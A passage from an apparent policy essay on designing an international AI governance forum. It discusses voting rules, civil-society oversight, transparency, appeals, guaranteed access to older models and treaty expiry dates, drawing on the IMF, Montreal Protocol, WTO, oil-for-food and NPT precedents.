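Equal votes would let many small countries set rules for laboratories they do not have. Votes weighted by money or computing power would let the countries with the most of either set rules for everyone else. In the IMF, for example, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes and the United States holds about 16%, so it can block them alone. The Montreal Protocol has a better rule for tightening its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. If the parties cannot all agree, a two-thirds vote is enough, but it must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

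An AI forum could require separate majorities of supplier and user countries. But if only countries with frontier developers counted as suppliers, the United States might be the only one, and it could veto any decision. Counting countries that make chips or host large data centres would add Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, among others. The United States might still refuse. After Évian, Capacity reported that the country opposed multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage. It would probably give up more control over standards for customers than over rules for its own laboratories.

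Civil society groups could sit on the committees that draft standards, as Wheeler suggested. Buchanan and Keohane also want critics outside the institution, whose interests are not too close to its own. Health campaigners showed the value of such critics after the Uruguay Round, when they and developing countries pressed the WTO to declare in 2001 that governments could license cheaper versions of patented medicines to protect public health. But independence is hard to secure. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, although Wheeler's commentary is critical of both. A forum could pay public-interest members from a levy on developers, without letting the developers choose who receives the money.

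The easiest reform would be for the forum to publish its reasons, since outsiders will distrust an institution that hides them. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedure from domestic law, in which a regulator publishes a draft rule, invites objections and answers them before it decides. Governments could still bargain in private, since negotiators tend to act tougher in public. When the forum withheld evidence for security reasons, it could at least say what kind of danger it had found.

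A government that lost its membership would need a way to appeal, just as a company that lost its certificate would. The judges hearing these appeals should serve fixed terms, and no single member should be able to block their appointment. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals court, and by December 2019 the court had too few judges to hear a case. A forum could avoid this by keeping judges in office until their successors took over.

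Guaranteed basic access would give everyone an older model, say one released at least a year ago, for health, education and repairing software, but it would weaken the incentive to join the forum. In the earlier worked example, a country guaranteed a substitute worth 80 would gain nothing by joining. If a year-old model is worth less than the open-weight models already available, as it might be, the guarantee would weaken the incentive only slightly and would mainly help people who lack the chips to run open-weight models.

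Corrupt officials could also exploit the guarantee. When Iraq was under UN sanctions in the 1990s, the UN let the government sell oil under UN supervision to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Developers could reduce this risk by giving accounts to clinics and schools without going through a ministry, although a hostile government might block the accounts.

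Expiry dates would require members to renew their consent. Buchanan and Keohane mention regularly reaffirming a founding treaty as one possibility. The forum's founding agreement might lapse after five years unless members voted to continue it, and each technical standard after 18 months, which would also suit the pace of AI development. Hospitals would need a promise that existing certificates would remain valid after a failed vote, perhaps for a year.

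The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best opportunity to demand faster disarmament in return for staying. Weaker members of an AI forum would therefore have good reason to keep its expiry date.
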